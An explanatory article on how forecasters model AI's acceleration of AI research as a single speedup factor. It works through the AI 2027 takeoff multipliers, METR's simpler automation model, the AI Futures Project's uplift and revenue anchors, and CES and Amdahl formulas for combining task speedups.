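# Modelling AI's acceleration of research as a single speedup factor

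## What a research speedup measures

A research speedup is the factor by which AI increases the rate at which people do AI research. At a speedup of 2 (2x), a laboratory does in one month the research that would take two months without AI. Forecasters use such factors to estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability, because a company that builds an AI model can use it to help build the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how that help grew at one company. Staff wrote their code by hand until 2023, when they began copying short snippets from chatbots. In 2025 they began giving work to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and edit code on their own, sometimes entire files at a time.

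Many forecasts represent all of AI's help with research as one factor that rises with one measure of AI capability. But people use "speedup" for several quantities, and a 5x speedup in one can be compatible with a 1.25x speedup in another.

### The research loop

Most work in an AI laboratory follows a loop. A researcher chooses an experiment, someone writes the code, the code runs on the laboratory's chips, and the researcher reads the result and uses it to help choose the next experiment. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the process in much the same way, and counts both coding and preparing datasets as part of designing an experiment. Researchers described a similar cycle in interviews with Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. They said that hypotheses came quickly and implementation took up the time, but that both were crucial.

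In practice, the research loop contains smaller loops. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a companion to the scenario *AI 2027*, describes a typical month in which each team does one small training run a week. Between those runs, team members do even smaller ones to find bugs. Ideas that do well get larger tests, and a few are used in the training run for the company's next model.

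Choosing experiments, coding them and reading the results all take labour, which people have supplied until now and AI can increasingly supply as well. Running experiments takes experiment compute, the computing power a laboratory uses to test research ideas, and some labour, since someone has to spread a large run across many machines and watch it for signs of failure. Kokotajlo and Lifland picture most of a company's computing power going into the big training run, with the teams sharing what is left. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a contrasting estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. If that estimate is right, a shortage of chips slows the research itself.

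The interviewees in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected that the time experiments take would hold back progress even if AI labour became abundant. They also thought this labour could get more out of the same chips by catching subtle bugs, testing ideas at smaller scale and choosing projects better.

That last skill is called research taste. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model by the group behind *AI 2027*, treats it as separate from coding and defines it as skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Unlike faster coding, which increases the number of experiments, better taste makes each one more valuable. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the example of an AI that chooses experiments superbly but can't help carry them out. Even if implementation took half of researchers' time,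 progress could more than double, because researchers would learn more from the same number of experiments. They also asked eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher, compared with everyone being at the median. The median answer was 6.25x, of which research taste alone accounted for 3.25x. The sample is tiny and the respondents were their friends, so the survey is mainly evidence that insiders think taste varies a great deal.

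### Four quantities

An invented laboratory shows how far apart the usual figures can lie in a single month.

| Quantity | What it means | Invented laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift | How many times faster a person completes coding work with AI than without it | 5x |
| Researcher uplift | How many times more a researcher gets done with AI across all tasks, coding and other | 2x |
| Progress multiplier | How many times faster AI software improves with AI helping the research than without it, at fixed computing power | 1.5x |
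| Overall pace of progress | The rate at which AI capability rises from all causes, including growth in computing power | 1.25x the rate without AI help |

Before AI, each researcher worked 40 hours a week, 20 on coding and 20 on everything else. AI now makes the coding five times faster, so those 20 hours shrink to 4. It makes the other work 1.25 times faster, so those 20 hours shrink to 16. The old week's work now takes 20 hours, so in a full week the researcher gets twice as much done.

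She now spends only 8 of her 40 hours on code, so she writes twice as much as before even though she writes it five times as fast. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, distinguishes code output from coding uplift because people reallocate their hours when AI makes one task faster. The example also assumes that she needs code and other work in fixed proportion. If extra code could replace some of the other work, she would gain more than 2x.

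Researchers have twice as many experiments ready to run, but the laboratory has the same stock of chips, so some experiments have to wait or be scaled down. The laboratory's software therefore improves less than twice as fast. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, under which a 2x gain in labour produces about a 1.46x gain in progress, rounded up to 1.5x in the example.

For the last row, suppose that without AI help capability would rise by ten points a year, five from better software and five from more training compute, the computing power used to produce a model. Kokotajlo and Lifland likewise attribute about half of current progress to training compute. If AI help raises the software part to 7.5 points and leaves the compute part unchanged, the total is 12.5 points, a quarter more than without AI help. Forethought's interviewees were discussing this overall pace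 when they gave a range of 2 to 20 times, with much uncertainty, for a future in which AI labour is abundant.

So one manager could report that AI has made this laboratory five times faster, another that the speedup is 25%, and both would be right. Public estimates for Anthropic differ in a similar way. Kwa estimates that researcher uplift there is probably above 2x, while the company reported an acceleration well short of a doubling. He thinks the most likely explanation is that the two figures measure different quantities.

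Researcher uplift can also refer to either speed or headcount. Kwa calls a tenfold uplift serial if AI is as useful as making every researcher work ten times faster, and parallel if it is as useful as having ten times as many researchers. Serial uplift is worth more than the same amount of parallel uplift when each step of the research can't start until the previous one is finished. Survey respondents who are asked about "productivity" have to decide which kind is meant.

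### The week without AI

Each speedup factor compares an actual outcome with a hypothetical one. Kokotajlo and Lifland frame the progress multiplier as a question to a company: how many weeks of work without AI would produce as much algorithmic progress as one week with it? If the answer is five, the multiplier is 5.

Nobody observes the week without AI, so the person answering has to imagine it, and the answer depends on what they may assume. Kokotajlo and Lifland rule out only AI systems from after 2024. Researchers in the imagined week may still use AI in a fixed role, for instance to generate training data or as the subject of an experiment, but not to think up, prioritise or carry out experiments. Computing power may grow by about 1% at most. The imagined company has the human staff it would have had if earlier hiring trends had continued, so a firm that stops hiring because its AI does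 the work is compared with a version of itself that kept hiring. Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that these conditions look inelegant and invite suggestions for better ones.

A laboratory with powerful AI would probably pursue different research from a laboratory without it. For simplicity, Kokotajlo and Lifland ask the forecaster to reduce such differences to a single dimension. They also recognise that if AI makes a discovery people would never have made unaided, no number of weeks without AI equals the week with it, so the multiplier for that discovery is infinite. They suggest reading a very large multiplier as a kind of average over fields, some with finite multipliers and others with infinite ones. That reading is loose, since an ordinary average that includes an infinite term is also infinite.

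Researchers also can't easily run the missing week as an experiment. They can assign single tasks at random to be done with or without AI, but no company will give up AI for a year to serve as a control group. People's own estimates of the speedup are unreliable. In a METR trial that Kwa recounts, software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

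Errors in estimating how fast research would go without AI carry over into forecasts. The AI Futures Project used to assume that current progress was as fast as it would have been without AI. By 2026 its forecasters considered this increasingly false, because AI was already contributing. Keeping the assumption would have made their model predict the automation of coding too early.

### Two reductions

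A forecast that uses a single speedup factor usually simplifies both what AI can do and the total effect of its help.

One simplification is to replace an AI system's many abilities with one capability score. A system may write code well, find bugs less well and choose experiments badly, but it gets a single score. A common score is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better software. Software gains count because they let a laboratory reach the same ability with less computing power. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues give, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A company that triples both its training compute and its software efficiency has nine times the effective compute.

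Effective compute still requires some other measure of ability, since "the same ability" has to mean the same result on some test. The AI Futures Project makes this point about its own model, and calls the idea that training compute is a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught".

The second simplification uses one multiplier in place of the task profile, which lists the speedup AI gives on each kind of research task. Epoch AI's taxonomy of AI research, for example, has more than sixty tasks in six categories, and Epoch proposes tracking how much uplift researchers get on each task. When Cunningham and colleagues fit their equations to data, they instead combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute into a single quantity of research effort. This lets them use the history of human research to predict what AI research will do, but requires them to assume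 that every kind of input acts on existing algorithms in the same way.

Either simplification can fail while the other holds. A forecaster might know exactly how task speedups combine but have a capability score too coarse to show which tasks will speed up next. Or the forecaster might use the score to predict every task speedup correctly, but combine them with a rule that doesn't account for a shortage of chips.

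A chain joins the two:

capability score → task speedups → research output → rate of progress → new capability score

A model with a higher score speeds up some research tasks. Those speedups and the available experiment compute determine how much research the laboratory produces, which determines how fast its software improves. Better software and more training compute then produce a model with a still higher score, and the cycle repeats.

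Cunningham and colleagues shorten the middle of this chain to a single link from capability to algorithmic improvement. They describe the link's strength with an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. They argue that a forecaster needs only this elasticity, not a full account of how human and AI researchers differ. METR (2026), in a note on the paper by two of its researchers, considers this link the most uncertain in the model. The shortcut is attractive because a company might measure one elasticity long before anyone understands sixty tasks. But Cunningham and colleagues also expect the elasticity to rise as AI becomes more useful in research and to fall if people, chips or data run short. This year's value may therefore be a poor guide to next year's, and some of the information needed to predict the direction of change is in the task profile.

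Forecasters have practical reasons for wanting one number. They can plot it over time and extend the line, or use it as a multiplier in an equation for the rate of progress. They can also ask researchers for it in a survey, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did for parts of their forecast, whereas few people would answer sixty separate questions carefully. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) adds the statistical argument that complex models can be more accurate but are also more sensitive to their assumptions and more prone to overfitting the quirks of past data. It gives the example of a parameter in the AI Futures Project's model that could by itself move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model does not separate research taste from software engineering. By contrast, Chan and colleagues, who want companies to track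 automation as it happens, propose more than a dozen metrics, including staff surveys, because they consider none good enough alone.

Two laboratories with the same overall speedup can gain different amounts from the same new model. Researchers at the invented laboratory code five times faster and do everything else 1.25 times faster, which gives 2x overall. A rival whose researchers do both kinds of work twice as fast also gets 2x, so a forecaster who sees only that figure cannot tell them apart. If a new model then doubles the coding speedup at both, the first laboratory rises to 2.2x and the rival to 2.7x. However fast coding becomes, the first can never pass 2.5x unless its other work also speeds up, while the rival could approach 4x. If the new model instead sped up all the work by the same proportion, the two laboratories would stay level, and the single figure would predict their progress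 as well as the full task profile.

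## How forecasts run on one multiplier

A forecaster can estimate how long people would need for some advance in AI and then divide by a speedup factor. Kokotajlo and Lifland did this in the takeoff forecast they published with *AI 2027* in April 2025. A model from August 2026, by some of the same people, instead extends the growth of today's factor to find when it reaches a value at which AI could do the work alone. In METR's simpler model from February 2026, the speedup makes progress faster, and that progress increases the speedup further.

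### Dividing human years by a multiplier

Kokotajlo and Lifland start from a superhuman coder, which their scenario places in March 2027, and estimate the time from there to superintelligence. A superhuman coder does the coding in AI research as well as an AI company's best coder. With 5% of its computing power, the company can run 30 times as many of these agents as it has researchers, each finishing tasks 30 times as fast as its best coder. The next milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, meets the same standard for the whole research job, including the choice of experiments. The gap between a superintelligent AI researcher and the company's best researcher is twice the gap between that best researcher and the median one, measured in doublings of the value of their work. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best human professionals at every cognitive task.

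For each step between milestones, the two forecasters estimated how many years the company's human staff would need without AI's help and with a fixed stock of chips. They also assigned a progress multiplier of 5 to the superhuman coder and multipliers of 25, 250 and 2,000 to the next three milestones. Between one milestone and the next, each equal portion of the work raises the multiplier by the same percentage.

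For the first step they estimated 4 human-only years, while the multiplier rises from 5 to 25. At the start, a year's worth of human research takes a fifth of a year, and by the end it takes a twenty-fifth. Adding up all the portions in between gives

calendar years = human-only years × (1/a − 1/b) ÷ ln(b/a)

where a is the multiplier at the start, b the multiplier at the end and ln the natural logarithm. Here that is 4 × (0.2 − 0.04) ÷ 1.61, or 0.4 years, a little under five months. The average multiplier over the step is therefore about 10, well below the halfway point of 15, because the company spends most of the time at the slower speeds. The first half of the work takes more than two thirds of the five months.

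The published simulation's median is 0.3 years, lower than the formula's estimate, because the forecasters see a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher, in which case the step takes no time. Including those cases lowers the formula's median to about 3.4 human-only years, or 0.34 calendar years. The formula also comes within 0.01 years of their 90th percentile, 0.95 years, and reproduces their medians for the later steps.

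| Step | Human-only years | Multiplier | Calendar years by the formula | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

By this arithmetic, 118 years of human research fit into about ten months.

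The estimates of human-only years come partly from judgement and partly from extrapolation. For the first step, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered several things the superhuman coder might lack. They guessed that people would take about two years if it needed only new training environments, and about five if those environments also needed much more computing power or if the missing skill depended on solving a scientific problem, such as learning from less data.

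They derived the 19 years from an assumption about diminishing returns. Suppose people need ten years of research, at the 2025 pace, to build an AI equal to the company's median researcher, and five more to reach the superhuman researcher. That second step increases total research by a factor of 1.5. The next milestone is defined as twice as far away, so the total has to grow by 1.5 twice more, from 15 years to about 34, which takes 19 years. If the step from median to superhuman researcher had needed ten years instead of five, the same rule would have given 60. A similar calculation gave the 95 years for the last step, with an 80% range from 2.4 years to a million. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the top of that range was probably too high.

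The simulation varies these years but holds the multipliers fixed and assumes no growth in computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland list both as limitations. They also asked professional forecasters at a company called FutureSearch for estimates. For the second step, three of these forecasters expected fewer human-only years than Kokotajlo and Lifland did (11.5 against 19) but more calendar time (one year against 0.3). Their answers imply an average multiplier of around 12, compared with about 64 in the published forecast.

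### Where 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 came from

Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that superhuman coders would make writing code about 100 times faster. Since the rest of the research loop would still take time, they expected a far smaller gain in progress. To estimate it, they listed the ways in which a company could use abundant code to get more from the same chips:

- giving most of the chips to the most important team for a while, since that team would no longer leave them idle while it wrote code (1.5x to 3x)
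- running smaller experiments where possible (1.2x to 2x)
- wasting less computing power on bugs and on runs that someone should have stopped (1.2x to 2x)
- testing more variables in each experiment (1.1x to 1.5x)

They also allowed for a loss of 0% to 20% because copies of one AI would share the same blind spots. Multiplying these factors gave 5.8x, with a 90% range of 3.4x to 10x. They settled on 5x and called it "just a guess".

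The same method gave a multiplier of 417 for the superhuman researcher, with a 90% range of 130 to 1,900. The factors included the coder's multiplier, 2x to 8x for better research taste from more thinking, and another 1.5x to 5x for better taste from cleverer thinking. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that the result "feels too high" and set it aside. They kept the coder's figure, but counted the implausible result for the researcher as a reason to lower it a little.

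Multiplying the factors assumes that each gain applies in full on top of the others, but some overlap. A team that has already shrunk its experiments has less computing power left to save by catching bugs. Forethought's interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies showed the same pattern. Their estimates for separate factors multiplied to about 14x on average, while their direct estimates of the total speedup averaged about 5x. The coder's 5.8x comes from the same procedure and may be too high for the same reason.

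For the superhuman researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland relied instead on two estimates from surveys. For one, they imagined that the company replaces every employee with a digital copy who works 30 times as fast. The company has no more chips than before, so each copy has a thirtieth of the computing power for the same amount of work. To estimate how much this would slow research, they drew on two informal polls. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median respondent expected ten times the computing power to speed up their research by between 1.2x and 2x. In a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that with a tenth of their computing power, they would work at 0.6 times their present speed.

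Kokotajlo and Lifland thought researchers at the leading companies depended more on computing power than these respondents did, so they lowered 0.6 to 0.4. They then extrapolated from a tenfold cut to a thirtyfold one by raising 0.4 to the power log 30 / log 10, about 1.48. They reported the result as 22%, which gives a factor of roughly 7 when multiplied by 30. The formula gives 26%, which would make the factor 7.75. Lowering the poll result matters much more than this error, because keeping 0.6 would make the factor 14.

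They multiplied the 7x by 3 to account for having 30 times as many workers, and arrived at the 3 by brainstorming what the extra workers could do. They multiplied it again by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the company's best. The 2.5 is the square root of the 6.25x from their survey of eight friends. They used the square root because they reasoned that a real company is already about halfway between one with only median workers and one with only the best. Finally, they cut the total by about half for the loss of diversity, a reduction they described as a wild guess. The result was 26, with a 90% range of 8 to 139.

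Kokotajlo and Lifland based their other estimate on the direct answers of the five interviewees, who imagined 30 copies of each colleague, all working 30 times as fast, and estimated that overall progress would be about 5 times as fast. They doubled this to get the speedup in software alone, since they attribute about half of current progress to training compute. They then multiplied by the same 2.5 for ability and got 24, with a 90% range of 5 to 112.

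The forecasters found 26 and 24 surprisingly close, and chose 25. The two estimates are less independent than they look, because both include the 2.5 from the same eight friends. The forecasters also subtracted for lost diversity only in the first estimate. If they had done so in the second, it would have been about 12.

A superintelligent researcher is defined as exceeding the superhuman one by twice the gap between the median and best human researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland assigned each gap a factor of 3.25, their survey's figure for research taste alone. Two gaps give a factor of about 10, which raises the superhuman researcher's multiplier from 25 to 250. For artificial superintelligence, they calculated a further factor of about 18 but lowered it to 8 to allow for diminishing returns, which gives 2,000.

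Each later figure in the forecast is a multiple of the 25, so an error in that number carries through the rest. If the multiplier were 417, and a superintelligent researcher's were still ten times higher, the second step would take about a week instead of nearly four months. It would take a year and a half at 5 and 24 days at 112, the two ends of the range.

The AI Futures Project replaced this model in December 2025 and added a disclaimer to the old one that it relied substantially on intuitive judgement. In the new model, the project put full automation of coding about three to five years later than before, largely because its forecasters now expected smaller speedups before that point.

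### Extrapolating coding uplift

By August 2026 the group was looking for a better way to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive. This is its milestone for AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) proposed tracking coding uplift and gave a simple model with three inputs. Kokotajlo's median values were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x when the Automated Coder arrives.

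The quantity that doubles is uplift minus 1. An uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help at all, so subtracting 1 leaves the gain. At 2x the gain is 1. Five months later it is 2 and the uplift 3x, and at further five-month intervals the uplift is 5x, 9x and 17x. The time to reach 20x, where the gain is 19, is

5 months × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months

which from August 2026 leads to about May 2028.

If the present uplift is small, the forecast depends heavily on measuring it accurately. Kokotajlo took 1.04x as roughly the lowest plausible value, from a METR trial whose results METR itself thought too low. The gain of 0.04 then has to grow 475-fold to reach the 20x end point, which takes 44 months, until spring 2030. The choice of end point hardly matters. Replacing 20x with 32x, the median uplift at the Automated Coder in the AI Futures Project's full model, adds less than four months.

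The forecast also needs an accurate doubling time, which Kokotajlo estimated from staff surveys at Anthropic. Over seven months, the reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x. The gain over 1x therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. He lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the second survey concerned Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend, and then to five months in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, going from 2x to 20x would take 15 months.

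Kokotajlo expects the staff to overestimate how much AI helps them, but argues that this needn't distort the estimated doubling time. If they exaggerate the gain by the same factor in each survey, the factor cancels when one result is divided by the other. This works only if the exaggeration stays constant as the tools improve and the surveys are comparable. But the first figure was a median among employees chosen for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second was a geometric mean.

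The 44-month case is a little odd because a forecaster who distrusts the surveys enough to start from 1.04x has no obvious reason to keep a doubling time taken from those same surveys. A different doubling time could make the date much earlier or later.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog questioned whether uplift can signal the Automated Coder at all. However much AI speeds up a programmer, the reader argued, it might still produce nothing without one, and then a company could not dismiss its programmers. Another commenter defended the extrapolation, arguing that AI was already taking over coding gradually, so uplift is a fair indication of how close it is to doing everything. The reader replied that managers might start giving work straight to AI long before uplift reached 32x, or the best coders' uplift might pass 32x while managers still needed them.

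The objection is strong because people could still be doing a twentieth of the original work at a 20x uplift. If that twentieth is indispensable, the company has very productive engineers but no Automated Coder. Using the 20x threshold therefore means judging that the last human tasks will disappear at around that point. In the full model they do disappear, because the curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do levels off above 100%, so it passes full automation at a finite level of capability. The forecasters chose this shape because they think it unrealistic that people will always be better at some important part of coding.

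### METR's simpler model

Kwa made the opposite choice in the model he wrote up for METR in February 2026, in which AI approaches full automation of research but never reaches it. He based the model on the AI Futures Model but reduced its 33 parameters to 8. It has two equations:

S′ = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

In the first equation, S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is the rate at which it rises. L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ express how much research gains from more labour and more computing power, and β expresses how much harder software becomes to improve as it gets better.

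The speedup factor in this model is 1 ÷ (1 − f), where f is the fraction of tasks that AI can do. Kwa assumes that people work only on the remaining tasks and never have to wait for the automated ones. If AI can do half the tasks, people spend all their time on the other half and complete twice as much research. At 95% automation the factor is 20, and at 99% it is 100. Kwa thought that between 25% and 50% of tasks were automated in January 2026, which gives a factor between 1.33 and 2.

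The second equation determines f from effective compute, C × S. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how steep the curve is. The two equations form a loop, because better software raises f and a higher f speeds up research.

Kwa's parameter ranges put α between about 0.1 and 0.35, so labour has only a weak effect on progress in the first equation. When AI automates 99% of tasks and researchers become 100 times as productive, software improves only 1.6 to 5 times as fast for a given amount of computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast already had a 5x multiplier when AI had automated only coding. Software also becomes harder to improve as it advances. Kwa puts β between 0.3 and 1, so once software is 1,000 times as efficient, maintaining the same percentage growth takes 8 to 1,000 times as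 much research.

Kwa ran the model many times with different parameter values, which he described as educated guesses based on other models and on asking around. Software efficiency initially grows fivefold a year. Human labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year, while computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. He gives the median date for 99% automation as late 2032 in his summary and mid-2032 in a later passage. In most runs, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its present level.

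The second equation and present trends largely determine that date. Fivefold growth in software and 2.6-fold growth in computing power together raise effective compute 13-fold a year. At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, going from 37.5% automation to 99% requires a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. At 13-fold a year, that takes 5.7 years, until the autumn of 2031. This calculation leaves out AI's acceleration of research, the slowing growth of computing power and the increasing difficulty of research. Since the full model includes all three and gives a slightly later date, AI's help in a typical run seems to offset, at most, part of the slowdown from the other two.

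Kwa's tests fit this reading. The date moved most when he changed β or the steepness of the automation curve, and only modestly when he changed the other parameters, including labour's share in research. He attributes the small effect of labour's share to the fast growth of both labour and computing power, which makes the balance between them matter little. He found that 99% automation came after 2036 only when both β and the speed of automation were near the pessimistic end of their ranges. He concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. But every run uses the same S-shaped form of curve, so the tests don't show what would happen if the last tasks were much harder to automate than the curve implies.

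Several of Kwa's simplifications make his forecast later. He lets AI's abilities grow no faster than the measured trends justify, rules out complete automation, and assumes that extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage of work on another. Another simplification makes the forecast earlier, because it lets enough computing power make up for any lack of labour. Lifland objected that infinite computing power would then bring infinite progress. Kwa found that less implausible than Lifland did, and added that the ratio of labour to computing power changes too little over the forecast for this assumption to matter much.

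Using one fraction for all research tasks also means that coding and research taste improve together, so the model can't describe an AI that codes very well but picks poor experiments. Kwa regards early research taste as an extension of the planning that coding already involves. The model leaves out later, superhuman research taste, which could make progress much faster than it predicts. It also omits any effect of AI on the wider economy that might feed back into research.

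Kwa spent about 15 hours on the work and warned against relying heavily on the exact dates. He wanted to test the model on the years before 2026, but AI had automated so little research before 2025 that there was almost nothing to test it on.

### Three anchors and one group of forecasters

The AI Futures Model requires an estimate of how capable AI must be to count as an Automated Coder, which nobody can measure in advance. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated this in three ways, which it calls anchors. The original anchor was METR's time horizon, the length of coding task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The forecasters chose a horizon to represent the Automated Coder and projected when AI would reach it. They had come to see serious weaknesses in this approach. Nobody knows which horizon is right, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree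 strongly about whether the horizon's growth will speed up, which can change the forecast date by many years.

The uplift anchor uses the same values for present coding uplift and its doubling time as the three-parameter model, but applies them in the full model, where AI's help also speeds up progress. Forecasters enter these values and use the model to find the capability at which AI could do all the coding.

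For the revenue anchor, they relate the leading AI developer's annual revenue to its models' scores on Epoch's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points. They guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn and find the score at which revenue would reach that level. Revenue also depends on things other than capability, such as profit margins and how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that enterprise pilots and favourable financing could keep revenue rising even if capability stood still. Another pointed out that competition could hold revenue down as models improved.

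The anchors produced similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck that they gave "basically the same answer, independently", and became slightly more confident in his forecast. He wrote that he had guessed the parameters and then calculated the dates they implied, rather than working out the dates in his head. The agreement is some evidence that his beliefs about uplift, revenue and time horizons are consistent, because the dates could have been decades apart if those beliefs had contradicted one another.

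But the same few people chose the inputs for all three anchors, and they already had a date in mind. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Four months later, his inputs to the three-parameter model gave May 2028. Nothing suggests that he worked backwards from the answer, and the AI Futures Project says its forecasters did their best not to look at results while choosing parameters. It also acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before setting his uplift parameters. Such a bias could easily have affected the inputs, because Kokotajlo's evidence ranged from two to five months for the doubling time and from 1.04x to 4x for present uplift.

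The three anchors would not be fully independent even if different people had chosen their inputs separately. Each anchor sets only the capability that an Automated Coder needs. The forecast speed of progress toward that capability comes from the rest of the model, including its assumptions about growth in computing power and about how much AI speeds up research along the way. If those assumptions are wrong, all three dates shift in the same direction and may still agree.

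Agreement between different forecasters would be stronger evidence, but the group has less of it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader noted that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for a later milestone, AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, had not drawn closer together over the past couple of years. One author replied that this was "increasingly causing me angst". Kwa's 2032 estimate is partly independent because he chose his own parameters, but he borrowed much of the model's structure and deliberately made it conservative. His milestone of automating 99% of all AI research is also more demanding than automating coding.

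Within three months, new evidence pointed to an error that the agreement had not revealed. METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from these findings that AI had made the company's overall pace of progress 1.7 times its historical pace. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November. The 1.7x estimate is uncertain, and outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. If it is about right, the August model underestimated how much AI was already speeding up progress, a quantity the anchors had not tested.

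The forecasters responded by keeping only the model runs in which AI's contribution to the pace of progress reached 1.7x in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, whereas in August Kokotajlo had put even odds on one before 2029. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speedup of 1.2x in May 2026, the dates moved later, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in runs that met both conditions than in most of those that matched the November figure alone. A simple exponential extrapolation of the uplift that staff reported, much like the August method, gave mid-2028.

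## How speedups on separate tasks combine

The 2x researcher uplift in the invented laboratory depended on the assumption that researchers need code and other work in fixed proportion. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. When σ = 0, no replacement is possible, and the scarcest kind of work limits research output.

### From task speedups to researcher uplift

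Suppose a researcher spends a share sᵢ of her time on task i before AI, and AI then makes her gᵢ times as fast at it. Kwa combines coding and other work with a standard economic formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, which extends to any number of tasks. Let qᵢ be the amount of task i that she completes, measured so that it was 1 before AI. Her research output, also 1 before AI, is

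Y = [Σ sᵢ × qᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

where Σ means adding up over all the tasks. With AI she can divide her week differently. If she now gives task i a share tᵢ of her time, she completes gᵢ × tᵢ ÷ sᵢ times as much of it as before. Her week yields the most research when one more minute adds the same amount on every task, because otherwise she could gain by moving a minute. This condition makes qᵢ proportional to gᵢ^σ, and tᵢ proportional to sᵢ × gᵢ^(σ − 1). The new shares have to add up to 1, and putting them into the equation for Y gives the combined speedup:

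U = [Σ sᵢ × gᵢ^(σ − 1)]^(1/(σ − 1))

At σ = 0 the formula becomes 1 ÷ Σ(sᵢ ÷ gᵢ), which is Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl was writing about computer programs that can run only partly in parallel, but the same arithmetic applies to a working week. If coding took half the week and becomes 8 times as fast, it now takes 6.25% of a week. The other half is unchanged, so the same work takes 56.25% of a week, and the overall speedup U is 1 ÷ 0.5625, or about 1.78.

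At σ = 1 the formula's exponent involves a division by zero, but as σ approaches 1 the formula approaches the product of the speedups, each raised to the power of its time share. Economists call this the Cobb-Douglas form. In the example it gives 8^0.5, or 2.83. At σ = 2 the formula gives the average of the speedups weighted by time, which is 4.5 in the example.

| σ | Researcher uplift | Time spent coding | Code written | Uplift if coding took no time |
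|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78x | 11% | 1.78x | 2x |
| 0.5 | 2.18x | 26% | 4.2x | 4x |
| 1 | 2.83x | 50% | 8x | no limit |
| 2 | 4.5x | 89% | 14.2x | no limit |

When σ is below 1, the researcher spends a smaller share of her time on coding as AI speeds it up, and there is a limit to the overall speedup she can get from faster coding. When σ is above 1, she spends a larger share of her time on coding and there is no such limit. A forecaster therefore needs at least a rough estimate of σ to learn much about researcher uplift from a coding uplift of 8x. Kwa infers from the growth in Anthropic's code output that σ between coding and other work is at least 0.5, which would rule out the strict form of Amdahl's law.

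The formula assumes that the researcher divides her time well. If σ = 0 and she kept coding for half the week, she would write eight times as much code, have no use for most of it, and complete no more research than before. All of the gain under Amdahl's law comes from the hours she moves to other work. A laboratory that adopts coding agents without changing anyone's job could therefore get much less than a 1.78x speedup.

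Coding is a bundle of tasks, so the formula also applies within it. Kwa divides code into low-stakes and high-stakes work, which he thinks substitute poorly for each other, and sets σ between them at 0.5. In his model, AI helps less with high-stakes code. When low-stakes code goes 8 times as fast, high-stakes code goes twice as fast. If each took half of coding time before AI, the combined coding uplift is about 3.6x. A programmer who judged by low-stakes code alone would report 8x, more than double the combined uplift.

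### Two laboratories that report 1.78x

Suppose researchers at two laboratories spent half their time on coding before AI. At laboratory A, AI makes coding 8 times as fast and helps with nothing else. At laboratory B, it makes every task 1.78 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, both laboratories would report a researcher uplift of 1.78x.

A new model then doubles every speedup that AI provides. Coding at laboratory A is now 16 times as fast as without AI, but the laboratory's overall speedup is 1.88x, and faster coding alone can never raise it past 2x. All work at laboratory B is now 3.56 times as fast as without AI.

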